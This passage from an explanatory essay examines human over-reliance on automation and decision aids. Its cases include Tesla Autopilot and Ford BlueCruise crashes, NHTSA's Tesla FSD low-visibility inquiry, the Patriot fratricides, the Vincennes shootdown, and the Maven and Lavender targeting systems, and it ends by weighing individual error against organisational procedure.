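He had seen Autopilot make this mistake before. The car's data showed it steering left, apparently near the same spot, on 27 February and 19 March. Both times he had his hands on the wheel and corrected it within two seconds. On 19 March he texted a friend that Autopilot had almost led him into the median again that morning.

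In several of the trust experiments, people relied less on a system after seeing it make errors. This driver had seen the same error at least twice in a month and could describe it, yet Autopilot was active for more than three-quarters of his last journey. The NTSB lists over-reliance among the probable causes. His messages suggest that he may have judged Autopilot fairly accurately but not paid enough attention while using it. If so, an explanation of Autopilot's weaknesses would have told him little he didn't already know.

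Autopilot measured the force of a driver's hands on the steering wheel as a test of attention, and on a road like this it could allow three minutes without any force before giving an alert. It detected no force for 43% of the final minute, but gave no alert in the last 15 minutes. The NTSB considers steering-wheel force a poor test of attention, because a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking. A driver could also wrongly take the lack of alerts as a sign that they were paying enough attention.

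The NTSB found over-reliance in three other crashes involving Autopilot between 2016 and 2019. In one, in Culver City, California, the car warned its driver 0.49 seconds before it hit a parked fire engine, compared with the seven seconds drivers had in the Delft simulator study. The other two drivers died, so investigators could not ask them what they had expected the system to do. Investigators usually have to infer over-reliance from a driver's failure to react, and have no separate measure of trust.

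### Cameras that watch the driver

Newer systems track the driver's eyes, which should be a better test of attention. Ford's BlueCruise does this with a camera and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. In early 2024, two Ford SUVs with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) includes over-reliance in the probable cause of both crashes.

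BlueCruise alerted drivers after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, but a brief glance back reset the timer. If half a second was enough to reset it, a driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.5 seconds and back for half a second would spend 90% of the time looking away and never receive an alert. At the speed of the San Antonio car, the driver would travel about 150 metres during each look away.

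The San Antonio driver was probably distracted by the navigation screen and had only glanced briefly at the road. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that this driver had received two alerts about 30 seconds before the crash, so the monitoring did produce warnings, though they may not have changed the driver's behaviour. In Philadelphia, the camera could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. That driver was also drunk and about 27 mph over the speed limit, so nobody can say how much over-reliance contributed to the crash.

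Ford told CNN that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Ford's statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, which concerns how Ford designed the system to work.

Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for vehicles it has never detected moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stationary vehicles to the sensors, and braking suddenly for them would endanger other traffic. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but does not mention the 65 mph rule. A driver who had watched the car slow for a stationary queue at 40 mph could reasonably expect it to do the same at 70 mph. The instrument panel would not correct that belief, because its icons show which mode is on but not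 which hazards the car will respond to. There is no evidence that either driver reasoned this way, but the manual shows how a true explanation can mislead by leaving out an important limit.

### Tesla's screen in fog and glare

An unfinished investigation is more relevant to misleading explanations. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also requires a driver's supervision. FSD relies on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can impair, and it is supposed to warn the driver when that happens.

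In 2026 the agency raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's reasons. In the crashes it had reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has since updated the detection software, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes under investigation. The agency also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting of crashes.

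NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, says that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to intervene. It asks Tesla to recreate what the car's screen would have shown just before and during each crash. If the screen draws only what the software has detected, it could have shown an empty lane where there was a car. That picture would accurately show what the software had detected but mislead the driver about the road, most of all in fog, when the driver is least able to check it. The agency has not yet published a finding on this.

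Condon mentions another open inquiry, which the agency began in 2025, into 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using self-driving technology. In September 2026 the agency opened an investigation into five crashes involving openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five were collisions with stopped vehicles. Opening an investigation does not establish that the software, or anyone's trust in it, caused the crashes.

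### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Air defence crews risk errors of commission, because their systems can recommend attacking the wrong target. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

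The British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working. The Patriot crew believed a missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board criticised the rules for classifying missiles as too broad and found that training had taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado would probably have changed course and the system would have reclassified it.

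The crew clearly over-trusted the classification, but they were also doing what their training required. The screen showed the label without reasons, so they could not see how loosely the track matched a missile. Displaying the matching criteria might have helped, or it might have made the label more convincing, since the track did meet those criteria.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war and found that the system's operation was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. During the war, Patriots engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If the system had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. A crew could have good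 reason to trust a system with a one-in-10,000 error rate during a mass attack, but much less reason when many friendly aircraft were flying.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more involvement and control. The crew of the US cruiser *Vincennes* had a great deal of both when they shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

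Accounts differ on what the ship's Aegis system, which combines radar, computers and weapons, had shown the crew. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected this output. They cite the case as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis recorded the aircraft's height, speed and transponder signals accurately, but the crew had to decide what the aircraft was. They had labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" because it had taken off from Iran. The recordings show it climbing steadily and sending a code that both civilian and military aircraft use. These data were consistent with an airliner, but they were not an identification that the crew could accept or reject.

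The crew introduced the errors when they read the screens and reported to the captain. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship when the recorded data showed it climbing. One operator also reported a code associated with Iranian F-14s. The investigators thought the operator's equipment was probably still set to the range of the airfield and had picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. They also thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read their data.

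The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. With a gun battle under way, he had little time to check the reports himself and relied on a crew he had great confidence in. On this account, he relied too much on people whose reports contradicted the machine. This does not fit well with either over-trust in automation or algorithm aversion.

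The display may have contributed, because the large screen showed the aircraft's position but altitude appeared on a separate, smaller readout. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended moving the altitude next to the aircraft's symbol on the large screen. The change is sensible, but nobody can know whether it would have saved the airliner.

### Maven in Iran and Lavender in Gaza

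Newer military systems help choose targets as well as identify approaching aircraft. No public investigation comparable to the NTSB's has examined how people used them in the recent wars, so the evidence comes from official statements, press reports and researchers' summaries.

The US military's Maven Smart System combines image recognition with other intelligence to find and track possible targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, an Army corps that used it before 2026 needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took. This helped the US attack thousands of targets in a short time.

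If 20 people produce as many targets as 2,000 once did, the staff time available for each target falls by 99%. Much of that reduction may be harmless because it came from no longer copying data between systems, but some may have come from less checking. Speed alone can't show whether commanders over-trusted Maven. To judge that, one would also need to know how often its suggestions were wrong and how often people rejected them.

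The main dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, is how long people spent checking its targets. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, although the military knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

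Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin judge that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. They make this judgement in a brief note in a paper on another subject, so it does not settle what happened.

The two accounts imply different failures, but neither depends mainly on how much the reviewers trusted Lavender. If the rule was to check only that a target was male, a reviewer who distrusted the system would still have approved a man it had wrongly marked. If commanders set a confidence threshold, they also chose how many mistakes to accept. For example, if they approved everyone with at least an 80% probability of being a militant, one in five of the people at that threshold would be wrongly marked, even if the probabilities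 were accurate.

### Individual error and organisational procedure

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin argue that accidents blamed on a decision aid are often due to human error, unless the organisation's procedures tell operators to follow the aid's recommendations uncritically. Investigators can distinguish operator error from faulty procedures by imagining a different operator who follows the same rules but whose trust in the aid is perfectly calibrated. If the accident would still have happened, the procedure is at fault.

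In Tempe, an attentive operator would probably have prevented the death or reduced the force of the impact. The NTSB found that the operator's inattention was a cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for failing to guard against complacency. Uber knew that its software was unfinished and gave a person the job of watching for rare failures. People do this job badly, and a review cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* found that they make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An organisation that relies on unbroken attention can therefore expect some operators to fail.

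The result is less clear for the Patriot crew. Someone who knew how broad the classification rules were might have waited, but only by going against their training while apparently under attack. On the *Vincennes*, a captain who trusted the Aegis data completely could still have fired, because the reports that reached him were wrong.

The distinction affects which remedies could work. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did. If their training was the reason, better training might reduce individual over-trust, but it would not help a reviewer whose orders allow only seconds for each target. After the Tempe crash, Uber changed the car as well as the supervision of its operators. It kept Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking available, and let its own software brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe.
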